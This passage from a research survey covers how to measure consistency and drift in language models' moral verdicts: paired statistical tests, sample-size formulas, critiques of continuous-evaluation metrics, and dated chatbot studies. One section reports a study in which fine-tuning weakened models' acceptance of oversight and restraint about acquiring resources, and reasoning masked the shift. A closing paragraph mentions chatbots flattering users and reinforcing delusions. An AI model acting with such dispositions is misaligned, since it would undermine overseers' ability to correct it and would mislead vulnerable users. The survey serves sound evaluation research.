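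Reasoning can also change how a model writes its answer. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 often put its "yes" or "no" in bold with a full stop inside the markers. Huang's strictest software rejected 2,400 such replies, about a third of the total for the main yes-or-no test, though all but one were readable. Rejections were more common on dilemmas where the model's stance was weaker, which is where format bias tends to be largest, so discarding them could have made the model look more consistent than it was. Huang repeated the analysis with the recovered answers included, and the changes went in the same direction.

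### Answers in the model's own words

One way to avoid any instability caused by the answer options is to offer none. Huang asked models to state in their own words the single course they would take, without using yes, no or a letter. A second model then classified each reply as choosing the greater good, the rule, or neither clearly, without judging the dilemma itself.

Transcription could have introduced its own biases, so Huang used judges from two families of models. Of 23,035 replies from 21 configurations, 97.5% contained a decision that both judges recognised. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply contained a decision. Reversing the order of the judges' options and changing their labels reversed no decisions. Huang also read 120 difficult replies without seeing how the judges had scored them, and again nearly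 all the uncertainty was about whether a reply contained a decision.

The model that sorted free-form advice for van Nuenen and Sachdeva did much worse, but it had five verdicts to choose from, and the advice came from models that had not been told to reach a verdict. Huang began the prompt by telling the model that it must decide. The high agreement is therefore evidence that a second model can reliably read a stated decision, but not that it can find a verdict in the gentle, qualified reply that a person asking about the tea would probably receive.

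The transcribed free-text decisions also matched the ratings well, with a correlation across dilemmas of 0.87 in the median configuration. Their correlation with the balanced yes-or-no answers was equally high. These correlations show that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly, from those where a model most favours the rule to those where it most favours the greater good. They would be just as high if free text shifted the judgement on every dilemma equally towards the rule, so the three methods could still give different verdicts on close calls.

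## Comparing evaluation rounds held at different times

Evaluation rounds held at different times have to be compared scenario by scenario, because the totals can match even when verdicts have changed. Suppose a model judges the same 100 scenarios in June and again in August, and answers "acceptable" to 50 of them each time. It may have given the same verdict on every scenario, or it may have changed 25 verdicts from "acceptable" to "wrong" and another 25 from "wrong" to "acceptable". Changed verdicts do not prove that the model changed, because an unchanged model also gives different verdicts on some scenarios when asked twice. Drift is a change between dates that goes beyond this ordinary variation.

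Individual answers commonly change in ways that cancel out in the overall score. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found this in compressed models, which developers have modified to use fewer computing resources, for example by storing the weights less precisely. A compressed model could be about as accurate as the original even though many answers had changed from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on a single task. The median share of questions on which correctness changed was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of these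 changes. The tasks also had correct answers, unlike most moral dilemmas, but changes in moral verdicts can cancel out in the same way.

### Which way the verdicts moved, and how many

Aggregate stability and scenario-level stability need different tests. A model has aggregate stability if its overall share of "acceptable" verdicts stays the same between rounds, and scenario-level stability if its verdicts on individual scenarios stay the same.

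For the aggregate, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores every scenario on which the rounds agree. Let *b* be the number of verdicts that moved from "acceptable" to "wrong" and *c* the number that moved the other way. If the model has no overall shift, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic is

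$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a large value means that the flips lean too far in one direction to be luck. Suppose 24 verdicts out of 200 flip, 18 towards "wrong" and 6 towards "acceptable". The statistic is 6, and 24 coin tosses would come out at least this lopsided about 2.3% of the time. Kübler and colleagues count only changes for the worse, because they want to know whether a model has degraded. For moral verdicts a shift in either direction matters, so the 2.3% covers both.

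Matching the scenarios also makes the comparison more sensitive. If there is no overall shift, the variance of the change in the average is the flip rate divided by the number of scenarios. If the flip rate is 10% and half the verdicts are "acceptable", treating the two rounds as unrelated samples would make the margin of error more than twice as wide as it should be, and some real changes would be dismissed as noise.

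In the example with 25 flips each way, McNemar's statistic is correctly zero because there was no overall shift. It does not show whether the model's judgement of individual scenarios changed, which can only be measured with several runs of each scenario in each round. Researchers can then apply the correction for paraphrase tests, with dates in place of wordings. The corrected figure for each scenario is (*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of "acceptable" in June and August. If the model was evenly split on every scenario in both months, half the verdicts would differ between rounds, but so would half the verdicts in two runs on the same afternoon, and the corrected figure would be about zero. If the model gave the same verdict in every run of a scenario within each month, all 50 flips would be real changes, and the corrected figure would average 0.5.

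To judge whether a corrected figure could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the labels "June" and "August" among the runs of each scenario and recalculate the figure, repeating this several thousand times. The results show how large the figure gets when the date makes no difference. Testing each scenario separately carries a greater risk of false alarms: with 200 scenarios and a 5% threshold, there could be about ten even if the model hasn't changed.

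### Running a round so that it can be repeated

Both rounds should use the same scenarios, forms and settings. The researcher should record the exact model identifier, temperature, reasoning setting, system prompt, token limit and time of each run, and keep the full reply as well as the verdict. A change in the software that extracts verdicts can look like a change in the model. Singh changed the rule for extracting answers from one model's replies to a mathematics test, and the measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% although the replies were the same. A researcher who has kept the full replies can run both rounds through the same extraction software.

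If a second model, the judge, classifies the replies, it may have changed too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of replies with human labels and having the judge rescore them at regular intervals. Because these replies stay the same, any change in their scores means the judge has changed. In one test, Li replaced the judge with a different Gemini version, and the method detected the change in all 60 trials and never attributed it to the model under evaluation. For two dated rounds, a simpler safeguard is to have one judge score all the stored replies from both rounds together in August.

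Researchers should also spread the runs out over time and mix original and reworded posts together. If they send every original post on Monday and every paraphrase on Tuesday, anything that differs between the two days will look like an effect of wording. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such differences by sending one physics problem to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no trend over the three months but report daily and weekly rhythms that account for about 20% of the variance in the scores. They suggest that providers may run models more cheaply at busy times.

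The evidence for these rhythms is weaker than the 20% figure makes it seem. The analysis tested nearly 90 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so about four would be expected to pass by chance, and six passed. The averages of ten answers also varied about as much as they would have if all 6,930 answers had come from one unchanging distribution. Tschisgale and Wulff's recommendation to space measurements evenly over at least a full week is still sensible, because it needs no extra runs and protects against differences between days, whatever their cause.

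Six paraphrases of the tea dilemma are not six independent pieces of evidence. If an update makes the model more suspicious of people who question their partners' choices, the verdict will probably shift on all six. The margin of error should therefore come from differences between scenarios. For each scenario *i*, the researcher averages over all forms and runs and calculates *d<sub>i</sub>*, the change in the share of "acceptable" verdicts from June to August. The standard error of the average change is then

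$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the *d<sub>i</sub>* and *n* is the number of scenarios, however many paraphrases each one has. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this can matter. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage made the standard error three times as large.

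A researcher who repeats the comparison every month for a year has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, if the twelve comparisons are independent and each uses the 5% level. Li simulated the common practice of having software test for a change after every new observation, which raised an alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that a change has occurred. If nothing has changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however often someone checks.

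Two models of similar accuracy would often swap places in daily rankings even if neither had changed. *GardenBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026 and worse on 23 and 26 August. It suggests that models may improve and degrade after deployment, but these reversals alone don't establish that.

### The Moral Consistency Pipeline

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Consistency Pipeline*, argue that a benchmark captures a model's ethics at one moment, while models and their uses keep changing. They propose software that evaluates models in a continuous loop, without a fixed set of questions or human labels. In each cycle, it generates a moral scenario, sends it to the models, scores the replies, and uses the scores to adjust the scenarios it generates next. They tried it on GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek with 500 generated prompts about fairness,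 privacy, transparency, coercion and alignment.

Each reply gets three scores. Lexical integrity measures whether the language is neutral and consistent. Semantic safety falls as the estimated toxicity of the reply rises. Reasoning coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the reply. A weighted sum combines them:

$$R = 0.3\,s_{\text{lex}} + 0.35\,s_{\text{sem}} + 0.35\,s_{\text{rea}}$$

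None of these scores records the verdict. Two polite replies could score the same even if one cleared the narrator in the tea dilemma and the other blamed them. The similarity score would also be higher for a reply that stayed on the topic of tea and anxiety, whether or not its argument made sense.

The printed formulas do not fit the results either. Semantic safety is 1 − σ(0.85 × toxicity), where σ is the logistic function, which equals 0.5 at zero. A reply with no toxicity would therefore score only 0.5 on semantic safety, and *R* could not exceed 0.825. The paper reports ethical scores of up to 0.94 for GPT-4-Turbo and 1.00 for DeepSeek, so either its toxicity scale includes negative numbers or the scores were calculated another way.

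The formula for stability over time uses the average of *R* over all prompts in a cycle. Writing *m*<sub>1</sub> for the average in the first cycle, *m*<sub>2</sub> for the second, and so on up to cycle *T*, it is

$$S_{\text{temporal}} = 1 - \frac{|m_2 - m_1| + |m_3 - m_2| + \dots + |m_T - m_{T-1}|}{T-1}$$

or one minus the average change in the mean score from one cycle to the next. To see what it misses, apply it to plain verdicts, with 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "wrong". If 25 of 100 verdicts flip each way, the mean does not move and the stability is a perfect 1, although half the verdicts have changed.

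| What happens to 100 verdicts | Stability by the formula | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 move from "acceptable" to "wrong" | 0.95 | 5% |
| 25 move each way | 1 | 50% |
| The model tosses a coin for every verdict in two rounds | about 0.94 | about 50% |
| The share of "acceptable" falls by 1 point a round for 50 rounds | 0.99 | at least 50% from first round to last |

Under this formula, a model that reversed half its verdicts scores as steadier than one that changed five. The last row shows a separate weakness. The formula averages the changes between consecutive rounds, so a gradual drift in one direction scores almost as well as no change. Comparing each round with the first would reveal the drift.

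The prompts also change between cycles, so a change in the mean could reflect easier or harder scenarios rather than a change in the model. The software adjusts the mix of prompts to keep the evaluation balanced and prevent oscillation, which could make the scores look steadier than they would on a fixed set. One version of the procedure also updates the weights of the scoring formula as it runs.

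Jamshidi and colleagues do not report a value for *S*<sub>temporal</sub>. They infer that moral reasoning is stable over time from a correlation of about −0.06 between a reply's ethical score and its latency, the time the model took to respond. That correlation shows only that slow replies scored about the same as fast ones. A model could reverse every verdict between June and August without its scores correlating with latency in either month. The researchers had also equalised latencies to between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds, so latency varied too little to reveal much of a correlation.

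The paper does report a Moral Stability Index, which is the mean score divided by one plus the standard deviation:

$$\text{MSI} = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma}$$

DeepSeek had a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.083, for an index of 0.748. GPT-4-Turbo had a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.067, for an index of 0.740. DeepSeek ranks as slightly more stable, although its scores varied more, because its mean was higher. A model that scored exactly 0.5 on every reply would have an index of only 0.5, despite being perfectly steady. In addition, the standard deviation measures variation between different prompts, so it is little help in judging whether the same prompt would get the same answer later.

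Continuous evaluation is still worthwhile despite these problems. If a provider points a model alias to a new version in July, a benchmark result from June does not cover that version. A model is also less likely to have memorised newly generated scenarios than famous trolley problems. An evaluator could keep a fixed set of scenarios for comparing dates and add new ones each month to check that the results hold beyond the fixed set.

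### Checking the measuring instrument first

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) first measures how much test results vary when the model has not changed. Its method adapts an earlier one from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which tested whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse.

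The drift study tests behavioural dispositions rather than verdicts on dilemmas. Its three sets of questions, called batteries, cover:

- self-interest, or whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task does not require (30 questions in six paraphrases each)
- acceptance of oversight, or whether the model accepts being stopped or modified (30 questions in six paraphrases each)
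- harmful requests, or whether the model refuses them (35 single questions from HarmBench, a standard safety test)

Two small open models answered them: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. A third model classified each reply as aligned or not.

Each version of a model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers. Both sets came from the same version, so the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. This holds even if the judge is biased, as long as it treats both sets alike. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

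An instrument that always read zero would also pass this check, so Kaplan created drift of known strength by fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Kaplan trained each version on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, but varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100%. Kaplan then compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers. This separates the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself, which matters because training on correct advice alone reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

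Kaplan also separated the judge's noise from the noise in the models' replies. When the judge scored 600 stored replies a second time, 98.5% received the same label. In comparisons between versions on self-interest, the judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73 to 96%. More questions would therefore improve precision much more than a better judge. However, a consistent judge can still be wrong, and its errors cancel only if they are equally common before and after the change. Kaplan had required the judge to classify even replies that took no position. When Kaplan excluded those replies, three of the weaker results were no longer statistically significant.

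When a comparison finds no drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift is still possible, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. With reasoning on, the Qwen version trained on 75% harmful answers differed from the 0% version by −1.2 points on self-interest, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9. A change larger than about 3 points is therefore unlikely. With reasoning off, the 25% version differed by −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. Neither result shows a clear change, but the second is compatible with a change of 9 points. The earlier study fixed its threshold for "no meaningful difference" before collecting data, which is stronger practice than calculating the bounds afterwards, as Kaplan did in the drift study.

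### Drift that reasoning hid

The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
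| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights had already shifted by 30 points when 75% were harmful. A short stretch of reasoning hid most of the shift in a separate experiment at the 75% level, where it was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens.

Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning may let its original safety training take effect. Qwen with reasoning gave aligned answers about 97% of the time, which leaves little room for differences between versions to show. This is part of the explanation, but it cannot account for a gap of nearly 30 points.

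The exact point where the shift appears is less certain. Kaplan ran the versions with reasoning on different server instances, and readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between instances. There was only one training run at 90%. But the 95, 99 and 100% versions all shifted by 10 to 14 points, so the overall pattern does not depend on a single result.

Rounds held on different dates must use the same reasoning setting to be comparable, and a steady result with reasoning on does not show that the model would be steady without it. Results also vary between servers, and two samples taken on the same afternoon will not include that variation. When comparing a June round with an August one, it therefore helps to repeat the June round a week later and use the difference between those two rounds as the baseline.

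The method should carry over to dilemmas with some changes. Kaplan chose questions whose aligned answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute, and the tea dilemma has no such answer. A researcher could instead track the share of "acceptable" verdicts, but because that share is an average, opposite changes can cancel out. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven dispositions did not clearly move, while self-interest fell by about 18 points. The breakdown of noise partly guards against this by including a term for real changes that differ between questions. That term was zero for the 75% version of Qwen with reasoning on, so there was no sign of opposite shifts cancelling out.

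### How many scenarios a five-point change requires

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the share of "acceptable" verdicts, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller's formula for the number of scenarios, with *K* runs of each scenario in each round, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_1^2/K + \sigma_2^2/K\right)}{0.05^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The terms σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances between runs of the same scenario in each round, averaged over scenarios. When there are two possible verdicts, this variance is *p*(1−*p*), which is half the self-disagreement, so a model that splits 90 to 10 has a variance of 0.09. The remaining term, ω², measures how much the real change varies between scenarios.

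If the probability of "acceptable" rises by five points on every scenario, ω² is zero. The average rise is also five points if one scenario in 16 goes from 10% to 90% "acceptable" and the rest do not change, but ω² is then 0.8²/16 − 0.05² = 0.0375. With one run per round and 90 to 10 splits, detecting this uneven change requires 7.85 × (0.0375 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 683 scenarios.

| Runs per scenario in each round | 90–10 splits, even change | 90–10 splits, one scenario in 16 reverses | 70–30 splits, even change |
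|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 566 | 683 | 1,319 |
| 2 | 283 | 401 | 660 |
| 5 | 114 | 231 | 264 |
| 10 | 57 | 175 | 132 |

Kaplan's estimates are similar. Detecting a five-point difference on the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions, each with 12 replies per version. The runs in the table can be spread over several forms, though the numbers rise somewhat if an update affects some forms more than others. Extra runs reduce only the noise within scenarios, so the uneven change would still require about 118 scenarios even with unlimited runs.

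Showing that a model has shifted by less than five points takes slightly more data than detecting a five-point shift. Two tests have to succeed, one ruling out a rise of that size and the other a fall. Singh's formula sets the sample size as if only one had to, so it gives about a 60% chance of success rather than the stated 80%. With the correct multiplier, two runs per round and 90 to 10 splits, the researcher needs 309 scenarios if the model has not changed and about 620 if it has shifted by two points.

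Running many scenarios once per round takes the fewest requests. For the uneven change, 683 scenarios with one run per round need 1,366 requests, compared with 2,310 for 231 scenarios with five runs per round. But correcting for self-disagreement requires at least two runs per round, and 401 scenarios with two runs per round need 1,604 requests.

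## Changes in a deployed model whose name stays the same

If a model's verdicts drift between June and August while its name stays the same, the provider may have replaced the weights, or kept them and changed another part of the system. Outsiders can rarely tell which. Most of the evidence comes from measurements taken on recorded dates, though providers occasionally describe what they changed.

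### What a snapshot fixes

A snapshot rules out new weights, which an alias does not. Anthropic also promises not to change the "configuration" of an existing model identifier, but it does not define the term. Several other things can still change the answer to an identical question:

| What can change | Does a snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| System prompt | No. Developers can keep their own constant, but a chatbot's provider can edit the one it uses |
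| Safety filters | No |
| Amount of reasoning | No. Users can keep the setting constant, but the model may reason more or less at that setting |
| Numerical precision | Not necessarily. A provider could run the same model with coarser numbers |
| Search results | No |
| Software that sends the request | No |

A safety filter can turn a verdict into a refusal without any change to the model. Storing the model's weights at lower precision mostly affects answers where the options were almost equally likely. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) lists weight precision among the possible differences between ChatGPT and the version of the same model that OpenAI offers to developers. Web search matters more for questions about the news than for the tea dilemma, where the prompt contains all the facts. Even so, a chatbot that looks up advice on caffeine and anxiety may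 find different pages from one month to the next.

The software that sends a request can add text to it. Programmers often reach a model through a command-line client, a program on their own computer that passes their text on. Huang intercepted the requests from three of these clients. Anthropic's client added a software-engineering prompt of 17,766 characters, roughly 3,000 words, and a list of 30 tools. Even at its minimum settings, it added about 500 characters. If someone sent the tea dilemma through the client at its default settings, the model would also receive several pages about writing code.

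The share of answers that Huang's software could read differed between requests through a client and direct requests by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.2 points for GPT-5.5. The client and direct answers also came from different dates, so the client may not be the only cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model compared over time through the same client, and for that model the date accounted for most of the apparent effect of the client.

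Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection that providers offer to other people's software, while most of the public uses a chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares the two on tests with correct answers and reports an average accuracy gap of 6.5 percentage points. The gap fell only to 6.4 points when the researchers added an approximation of the chatbot's system prompt to the API requests. The added prompt lowered the agreement between repeated API answers from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chatbot's 94.8%. Even an accurate test of the API can therefore miss a change that affects chatbot users.

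### Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven weeks apart

Huang compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026 with answers to matching questions about seven weeks later. Both sets of requests used the same client and the same model identifier, which refers to a snapshot. The comparison covered 768 trials.

| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the order of the options, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
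| Difference between "approve" and "oppose" questions, reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Runs with any reasoning at the low setting | 59% | 0% |
| Two dilemmas about a vet | Answered | Refusals began |

The order effect fell by about half, while the approve–oppose measure, calculated from the same questions, did not change. An evaluator who tracked only the approve–oppose measure would have missed the change. Both measures come from the crossed design, which separates a tendency to choose a particular word from a tendency to choose a particular position.

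The size of the drop is uncertain because the matched sample had only 11 groups of questions. Two larger comparisons showed drops of 41 to 48%, which makes a real drop more likely. The exact match at −0.273 is probably partly luck, since two samples from an unchanged model would usually differ a little.

The prompts also differed slightly, because the client's otherwise fixed text included the current date and a version number, both visible to the model. A new date probably did not halve the order effect, but this comparison is not enough to rule it out.

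Anthropic states that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of unexpected changes in a previously stable model. A new safety classifier could explain the refusals, and a new rule for when to reason could explain why reasoning disappeared at the low setting. Neither obviously explains the order effect, which changed with reasoning off. A general change in how the software samples tokens might explain it, but would probably have changed the approve–oppose measure too.

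Huang says that the data do not identify the mechanism, and found no notice from Anthropic about these changes. The results therefore do not show that Anthropic broke its promise about the weights, but they do show that this promise does not guarantee stable behaviour. The drop from reasoning in 59% of runs to none is hard to describe as one of the "minor differences" that Anthropic's documentation mentions.

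The change in reasoning also makes the June round harder to repeat. At the maximum setting, the August model produced about 80% as much reasoning as the June model, but it reasoned in every run rather than in 59% of them. A researcher who raised the setting to compensate would get a similar amount of text but would be running a different test.

### Why 85.6% agreement need not mean drift

Huang also repeated 920 prompts, byte for byte, on each of three other models days or weeks after the first collection.

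| Model | Time between collections | Matching answers | Change in average stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 97.5% | At most 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 98.8% | At most 0.007 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | 0.001 |

On the stance scale of −1 to 1, the averages hardly moved. Luna still changed 14.4% of its answers, even though its two collections were the closest together in time. Ordinary sampling could explain this. A model that gives one answer 92% of the time and the other 8% of the time will give different answers in about 14.7% of pairs of runs, however far apart the runs are.

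Luna may well show this kind of variation, because 16 of the 18 dilemmas in the main experiment were close calls for it with reasoning off, and the researchers ran it at a temperature of 1. To tell whether any of the 14.4% was drift, we would need to know how often Luna changes its answers to the same prompts on a single day. If that rate was also about 14%, there was no sign of drift, but if it was 3%, most of the changes need another explanation.

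The steady average does not rule out changes in the model, because opposite changes on different dilemmas can cancel out. On one dilemma, Luna's answers to identical prompts shifted noticeably between collections. The rate at which it answered "no" to two opposite questions, minus the rate at which it answered "yes" to both, rose by 0.17. This could be chance or a real change on that dilemma, but it would not show in an average over all of them.

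High agreement can also result from a bias towards one answer. Sonnet 4.5 strongly tended to answer "no", and a model that answers "no" to nearly everything will agree with itself regardless of the dilemma. Sonnet 4.6 was not among the three models, so their results are only a rough baseline for it.

### Thirty days of presidential judgements

A month of daily measurements shows more precisely when a change happened. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five configurations through ordinary chatbot interfaces from 13 September to 12 October 2026: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two reasoning settings. Twice a day, each configuration scored 40 actions by the last four US administrations for their long-term effect on the flourishing of the US population, on a scale from −5 to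 +5. Each also scored 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

These scores are not quite moral verdicts, because the prompt asked for an estimate of consequences over 50 years, based on evidence rather than political judgement. Weighing lives against income and institutions still involves values, but new evidence could give a model a good reason to change a score. In the tea dilemma, a model would have such a reason only if someone added a fact to the story.

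To measure movement over *d* days, Vasilyev took the average difference between scores *d* days apart. For a single action, this is

$$D(d) = \frac{1}{4|T_d|}\sum_{t,i,j}\left|v(t+d,i)-v(t,j)\right|$$

where *v*(*t*, *i*) is the score in run *i* on day *t*, and |*T<sub>d</sub>*| is the number of days that have another day of data *d* days later. The 4 is there because two runs on each day make four pairs. If a chatbot scored an action +3 and +3 on Monday and +2 and +3 on Tuesday, the four differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.5.

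Vasilyev calls this measure "drift", but it also includes ordinary variation, so it would be above zero even for a chatbot that never changed. The baseline for that variation is the difference between two runs on the same day, which was 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini configurations and 0.55 for Mistral.

The difference rose by 0.08 to 0.20 points from one day to the next. The order of the list, which stayed the same for both runs on one day and changed the next day, is a more likely cause than the news. A single day of news could hardly explain the rise, since the actions were months or years old. The rise depended little on how far an action had moved up or down the list, so a simple preference for early or late items does not seem to explain it. The chatbot scored all 40 actions in one reply, so a new order also changed which scores it had written before reaching each action.

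The scenario order and the date always changed together, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. Giving the two daily runs different orders would have helped. Still, the jump after one day was about as large as the change over the next 24 days, when the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every configuration except Mistral. A researcher who reshuffles the scenarios between rounds in June and August could easily mistake the effect of the new order for drift.

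After 25 days, the scores from Gemini, Sonnet and the two Opus settings differed from their earlier scores by 0.46 to 0.62 points. This was less than the difference between different models on the same day, which was 0.67 to 0.88 points. The two Opus settings, which use the same model, differed from each other by only 0.38 points.

Most of these differences would not reverse a judgement. Two different configurations gave an action opposite signs on the same day in 4.3% of pairs. Two runs of the same configuration did so in less than 1% of pairs for Claude, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini.

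### Three changes during the month

On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chatbot service. The main visible sign was a new name for the private chat option. The next day, the option to choose a reasoning mode disappeared. The old reasoning mode used Mistral's Magistral models, but the company does not say which model the new version uses.

| Mistral's answers | 13–26 September | 27 September–12 October |
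|---|---|---|
| Average size of action scores, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Confidence in action scores, from 1 to 5 | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Length of comments on actions, in characters | 31 | 90 |
| Difference between two runs on one day | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the other chatbots' average | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The new system gave milder and less confident scores, which varied less from one run to the next. Confidence was lower on every day after the change than on any day before it. A person who used the chatbot in both halves of the month would have received noticeably more cautious judgements in the second half, with little indication of why.

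A plot of Mistral's daily averages shows one abrupt change, but the drift measure makes it look gradual because days further apart are more likely to fall on either side of the switch from the old system to the new one. Only 1 of the 29 pairs of days one day apart spans the switch, compared with 7 of the 23 pairs seven days apart and every pair at least 16 days apart. Mistral's average difference between scores therefore rises from 0.67 to about 1.0 as the gap grows.

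The other two changes were temporary. Vasilyev asked the Claude models each day how recent their training data was. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it scored 4.6% of the actions zero, compared with 2.1% on normal days. It also scored the reforms lower, at 3.41 instead of 3.67. Its scores for the presidential actions otherwise changed little.

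A model's answer about its own training is weak evidence, but here it changed together with several other measures. On one day in the middle of the episode, Sonnet again answered January, and its comment length and its ratings of how much experts would disagree both returned to normal. This suggests that the service switched between two models or configurations under one name. The reported significance levels may overstate the evidence, because the test compares the six days with every possible choice of six days from the month. Each of the six days was next to at least one of the others, and neighbouring days may resemble each other for other reasons.

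Opus 5 became more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. At the higher reasoning setting, 14.3% of its scores were zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September, and the average size of its action scores fell from 2.89 to 1.97. Scores changed at both reasoning settings together, which suggests a shared cause. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July, and Vasilyev could not identify the cause.

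Because Vasilyev had picked the five days by looking at the scores, testing those days alone would have been circular. The study instead compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed at the 5% level. The episode also affects the 25-day figure for Opus, because only five pairs of days are that far apart and two of them start on an unusual day. Some of the apparent slow movement may therefore come from this one week.

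Three of the four services in the study, counting Opus once, showed an identifiable change within 30 days. The sample is small, and Anthropic's chatbot accounts for two of the three, but the result suggests that users should not assume a chatbot's judgements stay fixed even for a few weeks.

### The 2024 election study

An earlier study shows how hard it can be to trace such changes to a cause. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) queried 12 models almost daily for more than 100 days, from July to November 2024. Most of the full set of over 12,000 questions came from writing 573 basic questions in 22 forms each. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

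Most of the questions were factual or political, and some of the answers should have changed during the campaign. For example, a model with access to the news should have named a different Democratic candidate after Joe Biden withdrew. Cen and colleagues therefore separated questions whose answers could depend on campaign events from those whose answers should not, such as how the election process works. A few questions came closer to moral judgement, such as which candidate was the most trustworthy, but a news story could be a reason to change those answers too.

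A model's verdict on a moral scenario that contains all the relevant facts should not depend on current events. If a model without internet access changes its verdict on the tea dilemma between July and November, the cause must be the model, the serving layer, the software that sends the question, or chance.

The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured its distance from the model's average answer to that question. This method can compare thousands of free-text answers, but it cannot distinguish a new opinion from a new wording of the old one. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote both before and after an apparent change, but the later version began with an apology and worded the refusal a little differently.

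Several models' answers changed abruptly. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October, when OpenAI switched the alias from the May snapshot to the August one. The switch is a convincing explanation because no other model changed in the same way. On 3 September, however, several Claude and GPT models changed together, and Cen and colleagues could not explain why.

It seems unlikely that two competing companies updated several models on the same day, and two of the Claude models were fixed snapshots. The researchers may plausibly have changed their own software instead, particularly since the study switched to a different Perplexity model on that date. The paper does not report such a change, so this is a guess, but when unrelated models change abruptly at the same time, researchers have good reason to check their own records first.

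The answers also fluctuated from day to day at temperature zero. Cen and colleagues describe the source as poorly understood, but rule out randomness within the models because of the temperature setting. Later work on batching makes that conclusion doubtful, since the number of other users on a server can change an answer even at that setting.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October

Much larger changes can occur behind an alias. Kirgis and colleagues studied how chatbots respond to users who show signs of delusion or mania, or who are drawn to conspiracy theories. A second model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders looked for harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user or reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

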